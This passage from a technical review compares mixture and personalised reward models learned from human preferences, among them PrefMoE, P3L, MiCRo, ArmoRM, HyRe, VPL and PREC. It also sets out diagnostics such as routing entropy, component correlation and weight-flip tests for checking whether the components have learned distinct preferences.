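Yuan and colleagues give an example that fits this reading better than their own. In one hopper task, one component seems to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress, which they describe as competing preferences. But the Uni-RLHF instructions gave every hopper annotator both criteria, steadiness first and then distance, as for the walker, so a single annotator who followed them perfectly would use both.

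Two components can reproduce that rule. Suppose one scores a segment from 0 to 1 by the share of time the hopper stays upright, and the other scores it as 2 plus the distance travelled. If the router uses the first for unsteady segments and the second for steady ones, every steady segment beats every unsteady one, and distance decides between two steady ones. The mixture would predict the labels well using two clearly different components, even though no annotators disagreed.

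The same two interpretations fit the pattern of gains across datasets. PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT averages 8.4 points on the three replay datasets, which range from near-random movement to good running, and 3.8 points on the three datasets of more skilled behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think people agree more about skilled behaviour. But the replay data also contain more kinds of behaviour to score, which would favour a router that recognises situations, or just a larger network.

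*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the crowd's labels are hard to fit with a single reward. It tested several single-reward methods on labels from the same collection. None predicted the labels with a good log-likelihood, and choosing questions actively worked no better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd's preferences have several modes. However, careless answers would also lower the likelihood, and the study did not test a mixture, which might have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

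PrefMoE's size is the other unresolved issue. It has four cross-attention stages where PrefMMT has one, plus a router, and Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with a single model of equal size. Four controls would help to identify the source of its lead:

- **A larger PrefMMT** with as many parameters as PrefMoE would test the effect of size.
- **Four components with weights fixed at 0.25** would keep nearly all of PrefMoE's parameters but remove the routing. This version can represent only one standard, so if it scored as well as PrefMoE, routing would be unnecessary.
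- **Four separately trained PrefMMT models**, averaged, would test the effect of cancelling errors.
- **Labels from a program with one known reward** would remove disagreement altogether. If PrefMoE kept its lead on them, disagreement couldn't be the reason.

The last of these is cheap, and Preference Transformer kept most of its maze lead in a test of the same kind.

Without a balancing penalty, PrefMoE collapses to one component and is in effect PrefMMT. It should lose the benefit of the other three components whether they had learned different standards or just supplied capacity, so the collapse doesn't show which they did. Researchers seldom look at what the components of such mixtures represent, as Wang and colleagues point out for text reward models.

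### Related models for trajectories

Few other recent methods fit several reward functions to preferences over trajectories, and some methods with similar names do something else. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "mixture of preferences" for robots. The mixture learns from five demonstrations of a task and from the robot's own successes, without comparisons by annotators, and its components predict desirable future states.

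*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns robot rewards from many users, but its labels rate one segment at a time as good or bad. It therefore had to adapt earlier methods, which use pairwise labels, before comparing them with its own.

P3L is closer to a mixture in the sense used here. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, developed it for simulated driving, arm, humanoid and kitchen tasks. An encoder first turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. Each component is a direction $v_k$ in the space of these vectors, and the reward is a weighted sum:

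$$\hat r(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k \cdot \phi(\tau).$$

To find the directions, P3L computes the difference $d = \phi(\text{preferred}) - \phi(\text{rejected})$ for every label and applies principal component analysis to these differences, which finds the directions in which they vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may like what another dislikes. The method doesn't need a record of who gave each label.

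The labels have surprisingly little influence on these directions. Principal component analysis works from the covariance matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\,d^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[d]^{\top}.$$

Reversing a label turns $d$ into $-d$, which leaves $d\,d^{\top}$ unchanged, so labels can affect only the second term. If the crowd is evenly split on every pair, the average difference is zero and the labels have no effect. The encoder for anonymous data doesn't use the labels either. P3L's directions therefore mainly describe how the recorded trajectories differ, and only partly what the crowd cares about.

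These components may still be useful, because people can only have preferences about ways trajectories differ. But if speed and distance vary much more, the leading directions could leave out a small difference that people care about a lot, such as how gently a gripper closes.

Kalra and colleagues set the weights differently from PrefMoE, by asking a new user a few questions and using the answers to decide how much each direction counts. The weights therefore depend on the person and stay the same for every trajectory.

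## Adapting the weights to a person or a stated criterion

A mixture fitted to anonymous labels can at best describe how a crowd's answers split. It can't predict how the next person will answer, because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the value of the missing information as a game. A player bets on which of two items a user will prefer. Write $p_u$ for the probability that user $u$ prefers the first item. A player who bets before learning who the user is does best to back the more popular item. A player who first learns the user's preferences wins at least as often:

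$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max(p_u,\, 1-p_u)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_u[p_u],\; 1-\mathbb{E}_u[p_u]\big).$$

The two sides are equal if every user leans the same way on the pair, so the information improves accuracy only on pairs where users lean different ways. In the banana household, the first player wins 55% of the bets and the second wins 85%, averaged over the three pairs of shelves.

A single reward model could also use this information if it took a description of the user as input, but it would have to learn from labelled examples how each description changes the scores. A mixture already contains several complete reward functions, so it only has to learn a few weights, which should take far fewer examples.

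### MiCRo's first stage

MiCRo, the text method by Shen and colleagues, adapts to a criterion that the user states in words. Its first stage uses ordinary preference labels without any stated criterion. A frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each component is a linear function of that list. The router has 128 hidden units and sets the weights from the prompt. For one label, with $d_k$ as component $k$'s score for the preferred response minus its score for the other, the loss is

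$$L = -\log \sum_k w_k(x)\, g(d_k) \;+\; 0.5 \sum_k w_k(x) \log w_k(x).$$

The first term is probability averaging, and the second is a penalty that is lowest when the weights are equal. PrefMoE's penalty applies to the average weights over a batch, so its router can send different segments to different components without increasing the penalty. MiCRo's penalty applies to each prompt separately, so it discourages sending different prompts to different components.

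The penalty is also strong. If one of ten components predicts a prompt's labels perfectly and the other nine perform at chance, the total loss is lowest when the perfect component has a weight of only about one third. Wang and colleagues gained more from the second stage when the first stage favoured concentrated weights instead.

The labels came from two datasets that rate responses on named attributes. HelpSteer2 has five, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, such as clarity and humour. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings for each attribute into preference pairs, removed the attribute names and mixed the pairs. The labels conflict because they reflect different criteria, so the experiments don't test whether MiCRo can adapt to different people.

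After this stage, the router still can't resolve those conflicts, because it receives the same prompt whether a label marks the clearer of two poems or the funnier one.

### The Hedge update

The second stage freezes the components, adds the criterion to the prompt and retrains the router. One RPR prompt asks for a house layout in HTML, for example, and its criterion asks for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. For each labelled example, training takes four steps:

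1. Compute the router's current weights from the prompt and the criterion.
2. Compute each component's loss, $\ell_k = -\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability it gave to the preferred response.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\ell_k/\tau}$ and rescale the results to sum to one. These are the target weights.
4. Train the router to output the targets.

The third step is the Hedge update, a standard rule for shifting weight towards whichever of several predictors has been doing best:

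$$w_k^{\text{target}} = \frac{w_k\, e^{-\ell_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how far one label moves the weights. The table works through one update with three components.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability given to the preferred response | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
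| Target weight, $\tau = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Target weight, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Target weight, $\tau = 0.001$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At $\tau = 1$, $e^{-\ell_k}$ equals $p_k$, so each target is the component's responsibility for the label. The second stage is then the weight step of EM, with a router in place of fixed weights.

Shen and colleagues used much lower temperatures, 0.001 for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR. At 0.001, a component that gave the preferred response a probability of 90% gets about 70,000 times the weight of one that gave it 89%. Almost all the weight in each target therefore goes to the component that gave that one response the highest probability.

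This can favor a confident component over a more reliable one. Suppose one component assigns 99% probability to the right answer on six pairs in ten, but only 1% on the other four. A second component assigns 90% to the right answer on every pair. The first component is the router's target on six pairs in ten, so a router that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair learns weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture then assigns only 37% to the right answer on the pairs that the first component gets wrong, although the second component alone would predict every pair correctly. At $\tau = 1$, repeated updates would move all the weight to the second component.

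Something similar may limit the router's accuracy on some criteria. On the creativity criterion, MiCRo predicted 62.8% of test labels correctly with 50 examples and 66.7% with 150, while its best single component reached 90.3%. Shen and colleagues identified that component from the test labels, so no router could be sure of finding it. Across all nine RPR criteria, the first 50 examples per criterion raised average accuracy from about 70% to above 80%.

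At fifty examples per attribute, HelpSteer2 needs 250 labels and RPR needs 450, collected once for all users. At test time, users give no labels and only have to say what they want. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed some of the stated criteria artificially and that real users often don't say what they want.

### Named attributes in ArmoRM

ArmoRM, also a reward model for text, has components that are named in advance, so no one has to work out what they mean. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) fitted 19 components to ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. Each component is a linear function of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model's output, trained by regression to predict one attribute's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Most responses have ratings for only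 a few attributes, and training ignores the missing ratings.

The components predict ratings, so the labels determine their zero points and scales. Adding a constant to one component would make its predicted ratings wrong, which rules out the arbitrary offsets that cause problems in other mixtures.

Many of the ratings favoured long responses. To correct for this, the method subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each component:

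$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

with $\lambda_k$ chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If $\lambda_k$ is 0.4, a response with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.5 ends up with 0.6.

A router then uses the prompt to set the weights for averaging the 19 corrected scores. It learns from ordinary preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss while everything else stays frozen. The router can put most of the weight on safety for a question that invites a dangerous answer, or on correctness for a maths question.

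ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of text reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen layers. The largest gains were in the hard chat category, from 65.1% to 76.8%, and in reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%. The router's training data included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. The paper doesn't compare the router with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much routing contributed.

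By default, ArmoRM needs no information about the user and gives everyone who sends the same prompt the same weights. Someone who knows which attributes a user cares about can set the weights by hand. Nearly all the work happens earlier, in training, when the components learn from about 585,000 rated examples and the router learns from roughly a million pairs. People rated some of the examples, and GPT-4 rated many of the others. ArmoRM can't express a preference that none of its 19 attributes covers.

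For a robot, some attributes would take much less work to measure, because a program can compute speed, energy use and distance from recorded states. People would only need to rate qualities like politeness or a natural gait.

### A few labels from the user

Users who can't describe what they want may still recognise it. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) presents HyRe, which reweights an ensemble of text reward models to match a user's labels on a few pairs.

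The ensemble has 100 small output layers, called heads, on one shared network. Every head trains on the same pooled labels. To keep the heads different, the method adds to each one the output of its own random network, which training never changes. If head $k$ gets $m_k$ of the user's labels wrong, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-m_k}}{\sum_j e^{-m_j}}.$$

Each mistake thus divides a head's weight by 2.7. Suppose that after five labels, 10 heads have made no mistakes, 30 have made one and 60 have made two. The 10 heads with no mistakes then have 34% of the total weight, up from 10%.

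This is the Hedge update at a temperature of 1, with two differences from MiCRo. HyRe adds up a head's mistakes over all the user's labels before setting the weights, so a head can't get a large weight just by being confident about one answer. It also counts mistakes instead of using the logarithmic loss, under which a single careless label can reduce a good head's weight to almost zero. On one RewardBench dataset, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when Lee and colleagues counted mistakes, but only to 62.3% with the logarithmic loss. Temperatures of 0.1 or below put all the weight on one head, and extra labels then helped little.

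Lee and colleagues' results suggest that gains are more realistic with ten labels than with the one to five they advertise. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4 on RewardBench without the ensemble. With the ensemble, it scored 86.5 with one label per dataset, 88.5 with five and 89.7 with ten. This test adapted the ensemble to datasets with different contents, such as maths or refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about adapting to individual people.

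The heads add only 0.03% to the model's parameters, and reweighting them at test time requires no further training. A user could label a few pairs on which the heads disagree most, since those tend to be the most informative.

Reweighting is limited by what the heads have learned. They are all fitted to the pooled labels, so they differ mainly where those labels allow more than one interpretation. If 90% of annotators prefer a smooth path to a fast one, every head should learn to prefer smoothness, and no reweighting can then serve the other 10%. Lee and colleagues found a clear limit of this kind when they tested an ensemble on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reweighting it towards harmlessness raised accuracy on the harmlessness labels from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a reward model on them reached 73.3%. Averaging probabilities during fitting gives the components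 more freedom to differ, and Shen and colleagues got better predictions from HyRe's reweighting when they applied it to MiCRo's components.

### A continuous description of the user

A text system can adapt to new reward weights by generating several responses and returning the one that scores highest, but a robot's policy has been trained to maximise the old reward, so it must change too. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a policy that takes a description of the user as an input, so that it can adapt immediately. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested VPL on simulated control tasks and text.

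VPL describes each user by a list of numbers $z$, with 8 to 32 entries in the control tasks, and uses one reward function $r(s, z)$ of the state and $z$ instead of a fixed set of components. Small changes in $z$ can produce a continuous range of rewards, while a mixture can only blend the standards it has learned.

An encoder network reads a set $D_u$ of labelled pairs from one user and returns a normal distribution over $z$, written $q(z \mid D_u)$. This distribution is wide if the user's answers are compatible with many descriptions. The reward model and the encoder train together on the loss

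$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[-\log P(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the user's labels, with the Bradley-Terry formula applied to $r(s_A, z)$ and $r(s_B, z)$. The second keeps the descriptions close to a common distribution $p(z)$, so that one can later draw realistic imaginary users from it. The training data must show which labels came from the same person, but it doesn't need to include the person's name or any other details.

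The encoder can also reduce the second term to zero by giving every user the same description. The reward function then learns to ignore $z$, which leaves a single reward model for all users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this failure, called posterior collapse, in text experiments with VPL. Its test for collapse is to reverse all of a user's answers and run the encoder again. If the description hardly changes, it contains nothing about what the user prefers.

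Preference labels also leave the zero point of each user's rewards arbitrary, and one policy has to learn from all users' rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of a state with the average probability that the user would prefer it to each of 1,000 states from the stored data. If a state scores 0, 1 and 2 points above three comparison states, its new reward is the average of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, which is 0.70. Adding a constant to all of a user's scores doesn't change the new rewards. But these rewards are always positive, so a policy can get more total reward by prolonging episodes unless they all have the same length.

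To train the policy, the method draws a random $z$ for each stored trajectory, labels the trajectory's steps with the rewards for that $z$, and runs Implicit Q-Learning with $z$ as an extra input. A new user then labels a few pairs, the encoder maps those labels to a $z$, and the policy uses that $z$ without further training.

### VPL's control experiments

The users in these experiments were programs that compared pairs of single states, so the experiments don't test whether VPL can learn from people's judgements of whole segments.

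| Task | What users disagree about | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Which of 2 or 10 goals to reach | 5,000 sets of labels, 4 million stored steps |
| Robot arm | Which of 2 places to put a box | 10,000 sets of labels, 5,000 stored trajectories |
| Household bowl | How to rank 5 places for a bowl | 5 or 100 users, one decision per episode |
| Kitchen sorting | Whether to sort by material or function | 5 objects, one decision per object |

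Each set contained 2 to 16 labels from one user. In the maze, a user preferred whichever state had the shorter path to their goal. Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a standard reward model and with a method that learns how much rewards vary across users. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

VPL had the highest success rate on all four tasks in the main comparison, which the paper presents in charts without exact figures. In the two-goal maze, it did nearly as well as a policy with access to the true goals. The standard model averaged the users' rewards, and its policy went to the wrong place. In the bowl task, most users wanted the bowl on the desk, so the standard model's policy put it there for everyone. VPL still did better than the standard model with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users in the bowl task.

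Neither of the learned baselines received the test user's labels, so the results show that knowing something about the user helps, but not that a continuous description is better than a mixture. With two goals, a two-component mixture that computed responsibilities from the same labels could presumably do as well.

VPL can also choose its questions by their expected information gain about $z$, as Myers and colleagues did for their mixture. In the main experiment, questions chosen this way achieved the same success rate as random ones with half as many labels. The reduction was larger in the appendix, where about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones.

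A new user therefore has to give between 2 and 16 labels. Training takes many more. If every set in the maze experiment held different labels, the total would be between 10,000 and 80,000, compared with about 2,000 labelled pairs for most Uni-RLHF tasks. VPL can tolerate some wrong answers at test time. In a text experiment, it still beat a standard reward model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the user's answers, and matched it when they reversed half.

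### Personal rewards for robots since 2025

Robot researchers have since tried several less demanding ways to learn what one user wants. *TacStyle* (2026) is the closest to MiCRo's stated criterion. It lets a user tell a robot how to do a task, for instance to close a door forcefully. Such descriptions don't specify how much force to use, so training also uses preference labels between trajectories at opposite extremes, such as the gentlest and the most forceful. At test time the user supplies only a phrase.

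Two other methods first learn a set of trajectory features, so that a few numbers are enough to describe a person's reward. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), each user's reward is a weighted sum of learned features, and the robot estimates the weights from the user's rankings of several behaviours. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) learns the features from what users already do as they explore and customise the robot's behaviour, so they don't have to do the separate labelling task that earlier systems required.

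All reweighting methods fail if a user wants something that no component or feature captures. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward function itself. Retraining a whole reward model on a few new labels makes it overfit, and the robot may then be unable to do its original task. FLoRA instead leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction made from low-rank matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a rank-4 correction has 2,048 parameters, compared with 65,536 in the layer itself. Marta and colleagues report that this adapted simulated and real robots from few preferences, and that the robots could still do the original task.

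PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, gives each user one of a few shared policies. It was designed with devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind. US regulators require software validation for these devices, so a separate policy for every user would be impractical. Users rate segments as good or bad, and PREC models the probability of a "good" rating as the logistic function of the segment's score. A score of zero therefore means that either rating is equally likely, whereas comparisons between segments leave the zero point undetermined. Strict and lenient users may still set the zero point at different levels of quality.

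PREC first trains an encoder to predict how each action changes the state, which requires no labels. It then assigns each user to a single group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it trains each group's reward model on every user's labels, giving full weight to members' labels and 5% weight to everyone else's. This keeps a model from overfitting when its group has only a few members.

The tests used four simulated walking and running tasks and 30 programmed users, who gave different weights to three features, such as stability and energy use. Each user rated 50 or 100 segments. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC's policies gave users higher average satisfaction than VPL's and did better for the worst-off 30%. The advantage largely remained when errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

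The comparison favours methods that need little data. Thirty users supplied between 1,500 and 3,000 ratings in total, so VPL's encoder had only 30 users to learn from. A few shared rewards seem safer for a small group of users, but a new user can only get the best of the existing policies, and 50 ratings is a lot to ask of someone just to choose among them.

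## Checking whether the components learned different preferences

A mixture can predict labels well even if all its components have learned the same preferences. If they give identical scores, the mixing weights make no difference, and the mixture is just a larger single reward model. Wang and colleagues trained many versions of one text mixture. Two of them had similar accuracy, 71.4% and 71.9%, but the average correlation between the components' score differences was 0.75 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

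Policy scores are even less direct. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a policy can fail because its training went wrong, even if the reward was right, and can succeed with a wrong reward. For example, if a user ranks three states A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error shows up only when A is out of reach and the agent picks C instead of B.

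Four checks examine the components themselves.

### Routing entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its weights. For input $x$ and $K$ components, the normalised entropy is

$$h(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\ln w_k(x).$$

It is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one component has all the weight. With five components, it is 0.16 when two of them have weights of 0.93 and 0.07 and the rest have zero.

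The average of $h(x)$ over many inputs is near 0 both when the router sends different inputs to different components and when it sends every input to the same component. Researchers distinguish these cases by also computing the entropy of the average weights.

| What the router does | Average entropy | Entropy of the average weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every component equal weight on every input | 1 | 1 |
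| Sends every input to the same component | 0 | 0 |
| Sends each input to one component and uses all of them equally | 0 | 1 |

Equal weights are sometimes correct. The two members of the banana household disagree about every pair of shelves, and nothing in a trajectory shows which of them is answering, so the weights should be one half each, which gives an entropy of 1.

### Correlation between components

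If $d_k$ is component $k$'s score difference for a pair, the average correlation is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{corr}(d_i, d_j).$$

A correlation near 1 means that the components are nearly interchangeable, apart from the scale of their scores. A correlation near 0 is harder to interpret, because it depends on the order of the items within each pair. Wang and colleagues subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. Suppose that on four pairs one component has differences of 1, 3, 1 and 3, and another has 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their correlation is 0, yet both components pick the preferred response every time. Adding each pair in reverse order raises the correlation to 0.8. Including both orders, or reporting how often the components pick the same item, is safer.

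### Accuracy where the router uses a component

A component with a real speciality should beat the others on the inputs that the router sends to it. Let $S_k$ be those inputs, for example the tenth of the test set on which component $k$ has its highest weights. Its specialisation score is

$$\text{Spec}_k = \text{Acc}_k(S_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{Acc}_j(S_k),$$

where $\text{Acc}_j(S_k)$ is the accuracy of component $j$ alone on those inputs. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the component that received most of the cooking questions predicted 68.4% of the cooking labels correctly. The five components averaged 60.2% on them, so its score is 8.2 points.

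A component can also get a high score by being better at everything. In the same run, the component for questions about fiction also scored 8.2 points, but it was the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions. Its accuracy was 68.3% on fiction and 67.5% overall. The cooking component's overall accuracy was 55.6%, so the evidence that it specialises is much stronger. Comparing each component's accuracy on different inputs reveals this difference, which the specialisation score does not show.

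### Changing a weight

The last check is an experiment. Researchers set component $k$'s weight to a chosen value $v$, rescale the other weights so that they sum to $1-v$, and count how many predictions change. They pick a standard that the component supposedly represents, such as humour, and compare the results with those at $v=0$, where the component has no influence:

$$\text{desired flips} = \frac{\text{pairs wrong at } 0 \text{ and right at } v}{\text{pairs wrong at } 0}, \qquad \text{undesired flips} = \frac{\text{pairs right at } 0 \text{ and wrong at } v}{\text{pairs right at } 0}.$$

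"Right" here means right by the chosen standard. A component that always agrees with the rest of the mixture flips no pairs. At $v=1$ a component decides alone, so its desired flip rate is its accuracy on the pairs that the rest of the mixture gets wrong.

### Penalties for even routing and correlated scores

Wang and colleagues separated the components of their text mixture by adding three penalties to the training loss. For this version, which they call a sparse mixture, the loss is

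$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)] - 0.5\,h(\bar w) + 2\cdot\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{corr}(d_i,d_j)^2.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss under probability averaging, and $h(\bar w)$ is the entropy of the average weights in a training batch. The second term penalises even weights on each prompt. The third rewards even use of the components across the batch, which prevents collapse. The last penalises components whose score differences rise and fall together.

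Together, the two entropy terms equal $-0.5$ times the mutual information between prompt and component, divided by $\ln K$, so minimising them makes the router's choice depend more on the prompt. They sum to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ if the router gives all components equal weight on every prompt, and also to 0 if it has collapsed onto one component. They reach their best possible value, $-0.5$, when the router sends each prompt to a single component and uses all components equally. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfect balance across a batch can coexist with strongly specialised experts.

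Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of penalties and found that a router can be decisive and use every component even when the components are near-copies of each other. With both entropy terms but no correlation penalty, the router was decisive (average entropy 0.087) and used all five components, but the components' average correlation was 0.78 and their specialisation score was 0.06 points. With only the correlation penalty, at the same strength as in the main setting, the router collapsed onto one component. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

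The main comparison used questions and answers from 16 Reddit forums, which the researchers grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. No model received these categories in training. All three mixtures had five components on the same frozen reward model, and the figures are averages over three runs. Expert purity is the share of a component's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to the category assigned to it.

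| | Conventional mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Average correlation | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Expert purity (%) | 60.8 | 50.3 | 84.8 |
| Specialisation (points) | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |

An entropy of 0.996 corresponds to weights about two percentage points away from 20% each, so the conventional router weighted the components almost equally. The sparse mixture has a large advantage on every row, but its overall accuracy is somewhat lower.

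Purity is the weakest of these measures. Since 41% of the test questions are academic, a component with randomly chosen prompts would most likely get the academic label and a purity of about 41%. MiCRo's 50.3% is not far above that. Purity also depends only on the order in which the prompts rank, so tiny differences in weight count as much as large ones. The highest purity among the 27 combinations, 92.0%, came from a mixture that had nearly collapsed onto one component.

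Wang and colleagues ran the weight-changing experiment on RPR, the dataset of pairs labelled under named criteria. They trained ten components with the criterion in the prompt and removed it at test time. For each criterion, they raised the weight of the component whose 100 highest-weighted examples contained that criterion most often. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the sparse mixture's wrong predictions and turned few right ones wrong. Averaged over four weights, the desired flip rate was 4.2 points above the best alternative. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen component also changed many predictions. Much of the effect therefore comes from having components that differ at all, and matching them to criteria adds a smaller amount.

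### The conflict with MiCRo

MiCRo, which adapts its weights to a stated criterion, penalises uneven weights on each prompt. Apart from a constant factor, this penalty is the sparse mixture's second term with the sign reversed. With five components, moving from all the weight on one component to equal weights lowers MiCRo's loss by $0.5\ln 5 = 0.80$ and raises the sparse mixture's by 0.5. By comparison, going from random guesses to perfect predictions lowers the preference loss by 0.69. MiCRo's entropy of 1.000 is therefore unsurprising.

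MiCRo's components can differ despite the even weights. Shen and colleagues tested each component alone on nine RPR criteria. The best component for each criterion averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the best member of an ensemble of the same size. They used the test data to pick the best in both cases, so that selection doesn't explain the gap.

The two results probably differ because the labels differ. MiCRo's training labels could contradict each other on a single prompt, and probability averaging lets components separate to fit them. The Reddit labels have no such built-in contradictions. Which penalty makes sense depends on whether preferences differ between prompts or between people. If people apply one standard to cooking questions and another to legal ones, decisive routing is right. If half of them want short answers to everything and the other half want long ones, the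 correct weights are equal on every prompt, and the sparse mixture's penalty pushes the weights away from equal.

The correlation penalty has a similar problem because it squares the correlation, so it penalizes opposite preferences as much as identical ones. For the banana household's true scores, the correlation over the three pairs of shelves, counting both orders, is $-0.93$. Its square is 0.86, which is close to the maximum penalty even though the components have nearly opposite preferences. Penalizing only positive correlations would avoid this.

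### Topics and the gain from adaptation

Wang and colleagues also trained 20 components on a general collection of text preferences. The sparse mixture's specialisation score was 15.1 points, compared with 0.1 or less for the conventional mixture and MiCRo. A language model described each component from its 20 highest-weighted prompts. One component handled competition mathematics, another summaries, and another troubleshooting in the kitchen or home. However, the components had fewer than 20 distinct roles. Three handled requests for advice, and the weights of one of these correlated at 0.95 and 0.93 with those of the other two.

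The components mostly correspond to topics, and a mathematics component and a cooking component could have the same preferences. The router's only input is the prompt, so its weights show which prompts activate a component but not which responses that component scores highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The separation was still useful for adaptation. They used MiCRo's second stage, freezing the components and retraining the router on 50 labels for each of seven RPR criteria.

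| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| Sparse mixture | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |

Reweighting the components can only help where they disagree. Five labels were enough for reweighting to produce a gain of about 14 points, and the gains were largest where the original mixture did worst. Accuracy rose by 50.8 points on humour and by 4.7 points on factual accuracy.

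How much separation helps depends on the training data. When the components were trained on comparisons from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, the sparse mixture reached 79.2%, the conventional one 78.7%, and a reweighted ensemble 80.0%. In a test with five simulated users, the sparse mixture gained 2.5 points and the conventional one lost 0.7, but their final accuracies were close, at 94.1% and 92.7%.

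### When routing weights mislead

A component with a large weight may have little effect on the decision. Under reward averaging with shared weights, the mixture's score difference is $\sum_k w_k d_k$, where $d_k$ is component $k$'s score for the first response minus its score for the second. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.8 and a difference of $+0.2$, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a difference of $-3$. They contribute $+0.16$ and $-0.60$, so the mixture scores the second response higher, even though the component with most of the weight scores the first higher.

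In August 2026, several of the same researchers proposed measuring this product directly. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, define a component's contribution contrast as

$$c_k = w_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\,\big|,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. For each component they take the ten validation pairs with the largest contrasts and ask a language model what those pairs have in common. They also change the training penalties to act on contributions instead of routing weights.

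The paper compares three ways of choosing examples by using each to rank the test pairs for one 20-component mixture trained on Reddit data. The table gives results for the highest-ranked pairs, averaged over cutoffs from 1% to 10%.

| Ranked by | Component agrees with the mixture | Removing the component changes the prediction | Component's accuracy | Lead over the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
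| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% | 6.6 |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 |

On 22% of the pairs that the router assigned most strongly to a component, the mixture chose the response that the component rejected. Describing the component from those pairs would misrepresent its role.

The higher agreement for contributions is partly automatic, because the mixture has to agree with any component whose contribution is larger than all the others combined. The removal test avoids this problem, and the three rankings are nearly equal on it. Even on a component's top-ranked pairs, removing that component changed the prediction only about one time in twelve.

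Agreement can also be high because the components have all learned nearly the same scores, as they did without any penalties. In that case, components agreed with the mixture on 99.8% of their top pairs, and removing one changed 0.02% of predictions.

Ranking by contribution isn't better on every measure either. On the general text collection, the June version of the sparse mixture, with ranking by routing weight, showed a lead of 17.8 points over the other components, compared with 1.7 for the new method. Routing weights were better there for finding where a component outperforms the others, though not for finding where it influences the outcome, which contributions identified better.

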